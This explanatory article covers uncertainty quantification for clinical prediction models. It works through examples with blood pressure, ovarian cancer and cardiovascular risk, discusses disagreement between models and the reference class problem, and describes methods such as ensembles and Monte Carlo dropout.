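# Uncertainty estimates in clinical machine learning: when a prediction about one patient can be trusted

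## What a prediction about one patient says, and what its uncertainty adds

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate something the clinician does not yet know: whether the patient has a disease, whether they will develop one, or the value of a quantity such as blood pressure. Some models are regression equations with a few terms. Others come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts many internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers for past patients. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) report that thousands of new models appear each year and that most give a single best guess. An uncertainty estimate is a number, range or list that shows how far that guess may be wrong.

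For a yes/no question, the output is usually a probability. QRISK3, which doctors in British primary care use widely, gives a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and the figure informs advice on lifestyle and statins. If a model puts someone's risk of dying within five years at 0.3, a doctor might explain, in wording offered by Riley and colleagues, that among 100 people with the same characteristics we would expect, based on the model, 30 to die and 70 to survive. Nobody knows which group this person belongs to. The 0.3 is also not a fact about the person, as their height is. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* explains that these models estimate risk from associations measured across many people, which is not the same as measuring a person's true individual risk.

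A predicted risk such as 0.3 can itself be unstable. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) randomly resampled a heart-disease dataset 1,000 times, fitted a new model to each version, and compared the risks the models gave the same two patients. The average risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across the models (roughly, the typical distance from the average) was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. The researchers would flag the second patient as needing more information before any decision. Some tools display this instability. CRASH, a calculator for traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that interval is a high risk, whereas the same 0.59 would be little help if the interval ran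 from 0.081 to 0.891.

When the question is "how much", the model outputs a number in physical units. Developers train it on recordings paired with values from a trusted instrument, and it then estimates a new person's value from a recording alone.

### What accuracy and AUROC describe

Developers usually report how a model performs over a whole test set of patients. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular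 heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, from 25-second recordings at the wrist. Their paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, reports AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86. At 0.86, a network scores a randomly chosen recording with the arrhythmia above a randomly chosen one without it 86% of the time.

Neither accuracy nor AUROC measures how reliable a prediction is for one patient. Knowing that a model is 90% accurate doesn't reveal which ten patients in a hundred it gets wrong. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged, even though a patient who was given a probability of 40% is now given 20%. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), calls such measures essential for describing performance across a population but of limited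 use for judging one prediction.

### A reading of 146

Photoplethysmography tracks the pulse with light. A device shines red, green or infrared light onto the skin and measures how much the tissue reflects or lets through. The signal changes with each heartbeat because the volume of blood under the skin changes. The technique came into clinical use in the 1980s in pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen at a finger, and smartwatches now carry similar sensors. The signal doesn't measure blood pressure directly, so a model has to infer it from the shape and timing of the pulse waves. A loose or displaced sensor can spoil the model's input.

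Suppose a wearable sensor of this kind estimates a patient's systolic pressure (the peak in each heartbeat) at 146 mmHg, and treatment starts above 140. This example is simpler than practice, but *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) also uses 140 mmHg, taken from the 2024 European guidelines, as the systolic pressure at which the hypertensive class begins.

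Suppose also that the true pressure follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 146 with standard deviation σ. The probability that it exceeds 140 then depends only on σ. It is Φ((146 − 140)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Standard deviation of the error | 95% interval | Probability of being above 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mmHg | 140.1 to 151.9 | about 98% |
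| 8 mmHg | 130.3 to 161.7 | about 77% |
| 15 mmHg | 116.6 to 175.4 | about 66% |

The estimate is 146 in every row. A clinician who treats based on it will be wrong about one time in 44 if the standard deviation is 3, and about one time in three if it is 15.

Models that use only the light signal fall in the lower half of this table. Bench and colleagues tested theirs on surgical patients, whose true pressure was measured by a line in the artery. The average size of the systolic error was 8.4 to 10.6 mmHg for people whose other recordings were in the training data, and 12.3 to 12.9 mmHg for people new to the model. If the errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about four-fifths of the standard deviation, so σ for a new patient's reading is 15 or 16 mmHg. Always guessing the median of the training data, without a sensor, gave an average error of 14.9 mmHg.

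Harris and colleagues describe four versions of this decision near the start of their guide for QUMPHY, a European project in the science of measurement. In each version, a clinician has to judge whether some quantity exceeds a limit and, if it does, give a drug. The versions differ in the information that comes with the estimate.

A clinician can conclude very little from the predicted number alone. If the true pressure is as likely to lie above the estimate as below it, the chance that it exceeds 140 is more than 50%, but it could be 51% or 99%. All three rows of the table are compatible with the same prediction.

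A 95% interval narrows this down. With a standard deviation of 8 it runs from 130 to 162 and straddles the limit, so the clinician cannot be confident that the pressure is too high. Harris and colleagues count that as useful knowledge, because it is a reason to take further measurements, or to repeat the measurement with a more accurate device, before prescribing. With a standard deviation of 3 the whole interval clears the limit, if only just, and the clinician can start treatment with more than 95% confidence. (The table gives 98% because the 5% outside the interval splits between two tails, and only the lower tail falls on the wrong side of 140.)

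The full probability distribution also shows how large the remaining risk is. Even in the clear case, about 2% of the distribution lies below 140, and that 2% is the chance of giving the drug unnecessarily. In the case where the interval straddles 140, the distribution gives the clinician a probability of 77%, while the interval showed only that the value could fall on either side. Riley and colleagues suggest reading risk models the same way, by working out how much of the patient's distribution falls on each side of the treatment threshold. If the split is around 60 to 40, they suggest considering whether to gather more information.

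All of this depends on the interval's stated probability being correct. Harris and colleagues ask what happens if the clinician believes the interval in the clear case has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the real chance is 80%. They conclude that the clinician acts with more confidence than the measurement supports and misunderstands the risk of a wrong decision. In the running example, if the range from 140.1 to 151.9 contains only 80% of true values, the standard deviation is about 4.6, not 3. The probability that the true value is above 140 then drops from 98% to about 90%, and the chance of a needless prescription rises from roughly 2% to nearly 10%. The clinician would see the same interval on the screen and couldn't tell it was wrong, whereas a clinician given only the bare number at least knows that the error is unknown.

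### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by source. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains because patients with the same recorded data can have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, model choices or lack of knowledge, and could in principle shrink.

A model of allergic sensitisation built on a United States health survey has examples of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It uses two blood markers: IgE, an antibody involved in allergy, and eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. For a person with middling IgE and a normal eosinophil count, it gives a 0.443 probability of sensitisation. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* attributes this near-even probability to biology, since some people with that combination of markers are sensitised and others are not. This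 uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas the uncertainty for people with low IgE and a markedly raised eosinophil count is epistemic. The survey had only 36 such people, so the interval around their estimated risk is wide, and a larger survey would narrow it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of 53 papers on signals such as heart and brain recordings, explains why. If a heart trace is ambiguous, a second reader of the same trace cannot in theory do better, so the sensible step is a new recording or another kind of test. If the trace is clear but the model was trained on too few like it, a clinician may well read it correctly.

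In practice the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is blurred, as the allergy example shows. The 0.443 is irreducible for a model whose only inputs are two blood markers. If a third test separated sensitised people from the rest, the model could explain part of what looked like chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that what counts as irreducible noise in one model can become structure in a richer one. The reverse also happens. Filtering a signal more heavily, or drawing fewer features from it, leaves a simpler pattern to learn but makes more patients look identical to the model. De Jong and colleagues observe that this turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric.

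Researchers also disagree about what "irreducible" means. If a model's form is too simple for its task, some error remains even after the best possible training. *Position* (2025), a critique of how the field applies these terms to language-model agents, finds that some researchers call this error aleatoric because no model of that form can remove it, while others do not because a model of a better-suited form could. Many methods define epistemic uncertainty as whatever is left after subtracting the aleatoric part, so changing what counts as aleatoric changes both quantities.

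Defining epistemic uncertainty as "reducible" uncertainty does not work either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of training data gives any information about a hidden fact, but one observation from elsewhere reveals it completely. The uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, even though more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Similarly, another million recordings from healthy volunteers might teach a model nothing about the pulse wave of a patient in shock, while a few from an intensive care unit would. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which new data can be collected.

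For classification tasks, such as yes/no predictions, de Jong and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot adequately measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Estimates of the two rise and fall together, and where aleatoric uncertainty is high, the methods fail to detect epistemic uncertainty at all. They judge it infeasible, for now, to base the choice of clinical action on which kind a model reports. The distinction is therefore more useful for thinking about what could have gone wrong with a prediction than as two numbers on a display.

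### Whether to rely on the interval

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk of illness turn out to be ill. The corresponding property for intervals is coverage, the share of patients whose true value falls inside their interval. Coverage should be 95% for 95% intervals.

Both properties describe groups of patients. Harris and colleagues distinguish "global reliability", which an evaluator assesses over a complete test set, from "individual reliability", the soundness of the uncertainty attached to one prediction. They argue that a diagnosis based on a single prediction needs individual reliability. Good global reliability can hide poor individual reliability. If intervals contain the truth 99% of the time for four-fifths of patients and 80% of the time for the rest, coverage still averages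 about 95%, and the patient with the reading of 146 could belong to either group. Whether the clinician can rely on the interval therefore depends on the model, the data behind it and this patient.

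## Does a decision about one patient need its own uncertainty estimate?

Researchers who want an uncertainty estimate on every clinical prediction often begin with the conversation between doctor and patient. When a patient asks "Are you sure?", according to Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a tool built to be accurate on average cannot consistently supply the answer. They blame development methods borrowed from fields such as computer vision, where average accuracy is a meaningful goal. Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence*, restate the case at greater length and extend it to other high-stakes decisions. Together the two papers make roughly this argument:

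1. A clinical decision concerns one patient.
2. A model that is accurate on average can be far less reliable for some patients than for others, and the average does not show which.
3. A clinician who knows how reliable this patient's prediction is can decide better than one who knows only the average.
4. Each prediction therefore needs its own uncertainty estimate.

Decisions at the bedside clearly concern one patient, but clinical prediction models also have other uses. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a 1995 study in which Lemeshow and colleagues advised against using mortality models to decide the care of individual intensive-care patients. They still thought the models suitable for judging how well a unit performs or for sorting patients into groups in a trial. Errors about individuals can cancel out in those uses,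 so the argument for individual uncertainty estimates applies only where a prediction affects how someone is treated.

Chakraborti and colleagues support the claim about better decisions with the example of a system that predicts a patient does not have a disease, but with great uncertainty. They consider this equivalent to having no prognosis. A confident prediction of a moderate outcome would reassure the patient more, because it would rule out the worst outcomes and might spare them invasive tests. The example is persuasive, but it assumes that the clinician has another option when the uncertainty is high.

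### How far models disagree about one patient

Researchers can test whether average performance hides large differences between patients by building many reasonable models, checking that they perform about equally well on average, and comparing the risks they predict for the same person.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts. Estimation uncertainty comes from training on a limited number of patients, so another sample from the same population would have produced a slightly different model. Model uncertainty comes from the developer's choices, such as whether to use regression or a random forest (an average over many decision trees), and how to handle a variable like age. Applicability uncertainty comes from differences between the setting where a model was built and the one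 where it is used. Hospitals differ in how they define and measure variables, how they fill in missing values, and what kinds of patients they treat.

Barreñada and colleagues studied models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which guides referral to a specialist cancer surgeon. They started with 1,122 women who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 of them as a fixed test group. From the remaining records they generated a large synthetic dataset so that they could vary the number of training patients. They combined 33 modelling approaches, 6 ways of defining or completing the data, and 3 sources of training patients (hospitals in Leuven, Rome and Malmö), which made 594 combinations. They trained each combination on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models. Each model estimated the risk for the same 100 women, and the team repeated the process with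 larger training samples.

For each woman they calculated a 95% range, the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of her estimated risks. They also counted how many models disagreed with the majority about whether her risk reached 10%, a common threshold for this decision. The averages over the 100 women were:

| Training patients | 95% range, only the sample varies | 95% range, everything varies | Models in the minority, only the sample varies | Models in the minority, everything varies |
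|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every case. With 10,000 training patients, estimation uncertainty had almost disappeared, but more data of the same kind had barely reduced the full range, which was still 0.39, the difference between 5% and 44%.

When the models were trained on 10,000 patients, the full range of their predictions was 0.06 for one woman and 0.98 for another. All the models agreed about the decision for some women, but they split evenly for others. A clinician cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.93 which women the models agree on.

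Some of the 59,400 models were poor, however. Even with 10,000 training patients, AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. On a measure of clinical usefulness where zero or below means no benefit, the median was 0.18 but the worst model scored −1.5. Some of the spread therefore comes from models that a careful evaluator would have rejected. But Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors throughout, and expect that they underestimated the full uncertainty.

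Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023) made a tighter comparison in *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*. They trained six algorithms on the same 5,909 patients and tested them on 3,199 others. Using nine predictors, including the blood marker CA125, the algorithms distinguished benign from malignant tumours with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.92. Yet for 29% of patients, the algorithms' highest and lowest estimated probabilities of a benign tumour differed by at least 20 percentage points.

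Ledger and colleagues compared six algorithms, and how often two of them led to different decisions depended heavily on the pair. At the 10% threshold, one pair led to different decisions for only 3% of patients. The pair that differed most, in versions without CA125, did so for 30%, but it included a support vector machine, which had by far the worst calibration of the six. Excluding badly calibrated models would probably remove much, though not all, of the disagreement.

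Studies of heart disease show a similar mixture of real disagreement and correctable error. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) applied 19 techniques to the records of 3.66 million patients in England. All had a C statistic of about 0.87, which, like the related AUROC, measures how well a model ranks patients. For patients with a ten-year risk of about 10% on QRISK3, one random forest predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% and one neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 put above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below that threshold with another model, and 13.6% of the 691,664 patients at or below it would move above it.

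Part of the gap comes from how several of the machine-learning programs handled censoring, which is when a patient moves away or dies before ten years have passed. Many patients were censored, and these programs treated them as if they had stayed free of heart disease, so the predicted risks were too low. The neural network's estimates ranged from 23.2 percentage points below QRISK3's to 0.1 above, which looks much more like a bias than random disagreement. The C statistic, like AUROC, could not detect this pattern.

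Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used one type of model and varied the information in it. They rebuilt QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, on data from 3.86 million patients. Then they added further risk factors, the calendar year and the patient's region, and filled in missing measurements with more realistic values than the averages the calculator uses. Women with a risk of 9% to 10% in the first model had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% in the last, although the C statistic for women rose only from 0.86 to 0.87.

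Calendar year had the largest effect. The rate of cardiovascular disease was falling by about 4% a year, or roughly a third over a decade, and the first model didn't account for this. Pate and colleagues estimated that the first model put 6.65 million people in England above the 10% threshold for statins in 2016, and that the last model would move 3.79 million of them below it. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* reports that patients' QRISK3 risks also changed substantially once the model included differences between general practices.

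A model that accounts for the fall in heart disease is more likely to be right than one that does not, so not all of these results show equally good models disagreeing. But they support the claim that average performance hides large differences between patients. A clinic normally has one model and one number for each patient, and a good C statistic would not have revealed any of these problems.

### Six patients and nine ways to sort them

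Stern argues that an individual patient may have no single true risk, so better research may never show that one of the competing models is right.

His example has six patients, three of whom will have an event such as a heart attack. A prediction method divides them into a high-risk group of three, in which two have the event, and a low-risk group of three, in which one does. The high-risk group can contain any two of the three patients who will have the event and any one of the three who won't, so there are nine possible divisions. All nine have identical calibration and discrimination, but no patient is in the same group in every division. A patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group in six of the nine, and a patient who won't is there in three. Only a perfect method, which would put all three patients who will have the event in the high-risk group, would leave a single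 possible division.

In a 1995 study of intensive care, Lemeshow and colleagues found that two mortality models with similar calibration and discrimination gave many patients very different risks of death. They applied both models to 11,320 patients. The average predictions differed by one percentage point, but the two risks were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of patients and between 10 and 20 points apart for another 19.1%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors but had only three in common: coma, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and blood oxygen.

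Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A 54-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the groups of smokers, marathon runners and 54-year-olds, and each group has its own rate of heart disease. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that anyone belongs to an indefinite number of such groups. A model's list of predictors determines which group is used, and a different list would give a different risk. *Does calibration mean what they say it means (2024)* warns against the common mistake of assuming that a group's rate is relevant to a person's own probability merely because that person belongs to the group.

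Another approach is to start with a probability for each person and average these to get group rates. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) contrasts this with starting from groups. Starting from individuals removes the need to choose a group, but the individual probabilities are hard to check because each patient has only one outcome.

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within 12 months. If we have no reason to distinguish Sam from other people with the same recorded characteristics, their death rate is a sensible and helpful figure to use for him. But it may not be Sam's own risk, because it depends on which characteristics we chose to record.

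The interval that CRASH gives for a patient with a head injury describes the rate of bad outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics, not a margin of error around some hidden property of the patient. Barreñada and colleagues accept this and define an estimated risk in the same way. There is still a case for individual uncertainty estimates, because a clinician needs to know whether a different, equally defensible model would have led to a different recommendation.

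Blood pressure is different because the patient with an estimate of 146 mmHg has a true pressure at that moment, which a line in the artery could measure. But the reference class problem still applies to the interval's stated probability. The 95% is the share of intervals that contain the true pressure in some group of readings, and that share may be different among elderly patients or people with a loose sensor.

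Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that models trained on populations cannot provide the categorical certainty that individual diagnosis requires, and that clinical judgment has to fill the gap. They accept that such models can give useful probabilities for a particular patient. But clinical judgment does not provide certainty either, so the models' lack of it is a weak reason to reject those probabilities or the ranges around them, though it is a good reason not to present them as a definite diagnosis.

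### Benefit to the population

Barreñada and colleagues argue that clinical benefit across a population is enough to justify basing decisions on a model, even when its risk estimates for individuals are untrustworthy. They think we may have to accept that two models can do equal good overall yet disagree about whether to treat a particular patient.

Ledger and colleagues scored each of six ovarian cancer algorithms by its net benefit, which gives credit for referring patients with cancer and subtracts a penalty for needless referrals. At the 10% threshold, all six scored 0.33 or 0.34, against 0.31 for referring every patient to a specialist. A hospital could therefore do better with any of them than by referring everyone, although the choice of algorithm would change which women it referred.

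This argument is a sound defence of using a model without individual uncertainty estimates. It does not show that the estimates would add nothing, because it compares the model only with referring everyone or no one. A hospital could also follow the model where its predictions are stable and ask an experienced examiner to review the rest. This would benefit the same population more if the hospital can identify the unstable predictions and the examiner does better than the model on those patients. A trial would have to test whether it does, because a large spread between models is not enough to show it.

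An average benefit can also hide a loss for some group of patients. Riley and colleagues describe Fanconi and colleagues' study of people starting chemotherapy, in which a model's predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients in other ethnic groups. That doesn't prove that the model harmed anyone, but someone who saw only the average result would have had no reason to check.

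Barreñada and colleagues conclude from their results that doctors should acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss risks and treatments, and that an algorithm should inform the decision but not determine it.

### Two patients at 12%

A more technical objection comes from decision theory. According to Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, someone who must decide should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The width of the uncertainty range around the patient's estimated risk then makes no difference to the choice.

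Suppose two patients each have an estimated risk of 12%, and the threshold for treatment is 10%. The first patient's range is 11% to 13% and the second's is 2% to 40%. Many people would feel less comfortable about treating the second patient. To see why the theory disagrees, let the harm of treating someone who is well count as 1 and the benefit of treating someone who is ill count as 9. Treatment then breaks even at a risk of 10%, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. At any risk *p*, the average gain from treatment is

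9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1.

The gain from treatment is a straight-line function of the risk, so averaging it over a range of possible risks gives the same answer as calculating it at the average risk. For both patients the gain is 10 × 0.12 − 1 = 0.2, so treatment is better than no treatment.

Now suppose the doctor can order another test first. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each patient's risk is at one end of the range and the test shows which. The first patient's risk is 11% or 13%, with equal probability. The second patient's risk is 2% with probability of about 0.74 or 40% with probability of about 0.26, which again averages 12%.

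The result can change the decision only for the second patient, since both possible risks for the first, 11% and 13%, are above the threshold. If the second patient's risk turns out to be 2%, the doctor withholds treatment and avoids an average loss of 0.8. If it is 40%, the doctor treats, for an average gain of 3.

| | Range 11% to 13% | Range 2% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from treating now | 0.20 | 0.20 |
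| Average gain from testing first, before the cost of the test | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Value of the test | 0 | 0.59 |

Among 1,000 patients like the second, treating everyone would mean treating 880 who are not ill. Testing first would spare about 722 of them the treatment but would miss about 15 patients who are ill. With the weights above, testing first is better unless the test itself is expensive or dangerous.

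So the objection is correct about a forced choice, but the doctor can often repeat a measurement, order a scan, ask a colleague or wait a week before deciding. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Riley and colleagues quote, that we may also want to know how confident we should be in a decision, and that too little confidence is a reason for further research.

The example works only if the test can show where in the range the patient belongs. Measuring a missing marker can do that, but no test on this patient can make up for too few patients in the training data. If the range is wide because algorithms give different predictions, it may be more useful to set the model aside and rely on other evidence. Without knowing why the range is wide, the doctor can't tell whether to order a test or set the model aside.

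A narrow range can also mislead. A biopsy that showed with certainty whether the disease is present would be worth 0.88 on the same scale for both patients. The doctor would treat only the 12% who are ill, which would raise the average gain from 0.2 to 1.08. The range of 11% to 13% means that the risk is well established, but 88 of every 100 people with that risk are healthy, and a test for the disease itself can identify them.

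Even someone who cares only about the average risk, as in expected-utility reasoning, has to work out the uncertainty to calculate that average properly. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation, with its single best set of coefficients, gives 5.1%. When the researchers resampled the training data, refitted the model many times and averaged the resulting risks, they got 4.7%, which points to no biopsy. The two figures differ because the distribution of possible risks is lopsided and the equation is nonlinear. A gap of 0.4 percentage points will rarely matter, because it can only change a decision very close to the threshold.

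### What patients and reviewers can do with a range

Much of Riley and colleagues' case for reporting uncertainty concerns the people who decide whether a model should be used at the bedside at all, such as regulators, journal reviewers and guideline committees. These people rarely have to choose immediately, and they can ask for more evidence.

Riley and colleagues used the same method to develop two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, training one on 40,830 patients and the other on 500. The model trained on 500 estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. A reviewer who saw only the 24% would have no reason to doubt it. With the interval, the reviewer can see that the model is unfit to guide decisions for some patients, and can reject it or ask for a larger study. Breaking the intervals down by group would also show whether the model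 had too little data on, say, a particular ethnic minority.

Their other main reason is shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Applying a single threshold, like the 10% used above, treats everyone as weighing benefits and harms in the same way. Riley and colleagues imagine two men with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decide that even a 10% risk is too low to justify a biopsy. A healthy man of 40, with much more to gain from early treatment, might just as reasonably worry about the 10% and ask for another test.

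Patients who advised the researchers generally wanted to hear about the uncertainty in their own predictions. One member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and wondered how reliable it could have been. This person thought that knowing the uncertainty might have changed the treatment and would have helped the family weigh it against the side effects. The group member also accepted that some families would not want the information, and that it might make no difference where only one treatment exists. These patients had volunteered to advise on research, so their views show that some patients want a range, but not how many do.

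Riley and colleagues do not recommend telling every patient how uncertain their prediction is. A probability already expresses uncertainty, and adding a second measure of it may confuse people or make them anxious. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids also advises caution. A tool can calculate the uncertainty every time, and the doctor can decide when to discuss it.

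### What the usual interval leaves out

In practice, the intervals that developers can most easily calculate, including those from resampling the training data, mainly reflect estimation uncertainty, which is only part of the total. In the ovarian cancer study, this part shrank to 0.04 while the full range stayed at 0.39.

A woman with a QRISK2 heart disease risk between 9% and 10% would have had a conventional 95% interval of about 9.1% to 9.9%. This interval is narrow because the model used millions of records, and it lies entirely below the statin threshold. But across the models that Pate and colleagues built, the range was 4.4% to 16.3%, which spans the threshold.

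A wide interval of this kind gives the clinician good grounds to distrust a prediction, because sampling alone is enough to make it unstable, but a narrow interval doesn't rule out other sources of error. Barreñada and colleagues therefore suggest using sampling uncertainty only to identify predictions that shouldn't be trusted, for instance by withholding any that rest on the equivalent of fewer than 10 patients. Model and applicability uncertainty are harder to quantify, since the possible choices are practically endless and most studies report only one model.

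Banerji and colleagues are hopeful about conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set to build prediction sets with guaranteed average coverage. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that this average can hide poor coverage for patients who are rare in the data, and that an exact guarantee for every individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

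## Producing an uncertainty estimate for one patient

Developers can train a model to output a measure of its own error, compare several models' predictions for the same patient, or measure a finished model's errors on patients kept out of training (a calibration set). These approaches detect different sources of error, so many systems combine them.

### A network with two outputs

A neural network passes a patient's data through layers of calculating units, called nodes, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. A network for blood pressure usually ends in a single node that outputs the estimate. Harris and colleagues describe a version that ends in two nodes. One outputs a mean, μ, which serves as the estimate. The other outputs the logarithm of a variance, σ², so the variance is always positive. The mean and variance define a bell curve for this patient's true pressure.

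Each training recording comes with a true pressure, y, but nobody can supply the correct σ, so the network has to learn it from the size of its errors. Training looks for the weights that give the smallest total, over all recordings, of

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

Suppose the estimate for one recording is wrong by 10 mmHg. With σ = 2, the expression is 13.2, because dividing by a small variance makes the error term large. With σ = 50, the error term is nearly zero, but the logarithm is larger and the total is 3.9. The minimum, 2.8, is at σ = 10, the size of the error. Across many similar recordings, the best σ² is their average squared error.

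This method takes almost no extra computation, since there is still one network to train and one calculation per patient. But σ covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Training produces a single set of weights, so the output doesn't show how μ or σ would have changed with other training patients. σ may be small even for a recording unlike any in the training data. The method also assumes a bell curve. Quantile regression avoids that assumption by training the network to output the ends of an interval directly, such as the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

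When the answer is a diagnosis, the network's last layer produces a raw score for each possible diagnosis, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities also describe only aleatoric uncertainty. Gheiji and colleagues point out that softmax produces them for every input, however unusual, so a probability of 0.99 does not show that the training data included a similar case.

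### Dropout and ensembles

To capture epistemic uncertainty, developers need to know how far the prediction would move if the network had turned out differently.

Monte Carlo dropout approximates epistemic uncertainty while training only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of nodes at each step. Developers normally stop using it once training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep it on and run the same patient's data through the network, say, 50 times, with different nodes switched off each time. The spread of the 50 predictions is the uncertainty estimate. This takes 50 times as much calculation as a single run.

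A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same data. Each starts from different random weights, so the trained networks differ slightly. Five networks need five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times as much storage.

Harris and colleagues combine the results in the same way for both methods. If network *m* outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the combined estimate μ\* is the average of the means, and the combined variance is

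σ\*² = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ\*)².

The average predicted variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the networks' means represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate a patient's systolic pressure at 140, 143, 146, 149 and 152 mmHg, each with a standard deviation of 8. The combined estimate is 146. The average predicted variance is 64 and the variance between the means is 18, so the total is 82 and the standard deviation is about 9.1. Including the variance between the means lowers the probability that the true pressure is above 140 only slightly, from 77% to about 75%.

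Harris and colleagues approximate the combined distribution with a bell curve. Suppose two networks estimate 130 and 162, each with a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives a mean of 146 and a standard deviation of 16.3, and a bell curve with those values puts 64% of the probability above 140. Averaging the two networks' curves instead puts 50% above 140 and almost none near 146. When networks disagree this much, a display should show their separate predictions.

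Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 networks to predict whether intensive-care patients in Boston would die in hospital. The networks differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their AUROCs averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so a developer could have picked any of them. Yet for some patients, the networks' predicted risks of death differed by up to 57.5 percentage points. The team then set a threshold for each network so that it identified 70% of deaths. The resulting classifications matched across networks for some patients and differed for others.

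Few hospitals would run an ensemble of 200 networks. As an alternative, Dusenberry and colleagues trained a single Bayesian network, in which some weights are bell curves instead of fixed numbers, and each prediction uses new values drawn from those curves. The best version for the Boston data used bell curves only for the weights that turn items such as drugs, laboratory tests and words in the notes into numbers. It had 7.2 million parameters, compared with 6.2 million for each member of the ensemble, and its AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.864 for the whole ensemble. The spread of its predictions looked similar to the ensemble's for the four patients whose results the team plotted.

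Dropout takes less computation than an ensemble, but its networks all come from one trained network and may be too alike. Harris and colleagues explain that separately trained networks can arrive at quite different solutions, although an ensemble misses the smaller variations around each one. Dropout's results also depend on how many nodes the developer switches off. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) applied dropout to a network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans and predicts their grade and two genetic features. They trained the network on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236. The network's probabilities were most reliable at moderate dropout rates. Ensembles were about as useful as dropout for finding errors, and neither method was best on every task. A review by Lambert and colleagues, which the glioma paper cites, found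 that dropout was the most common method in 218 papers on medical imaging, followed by ensembles.

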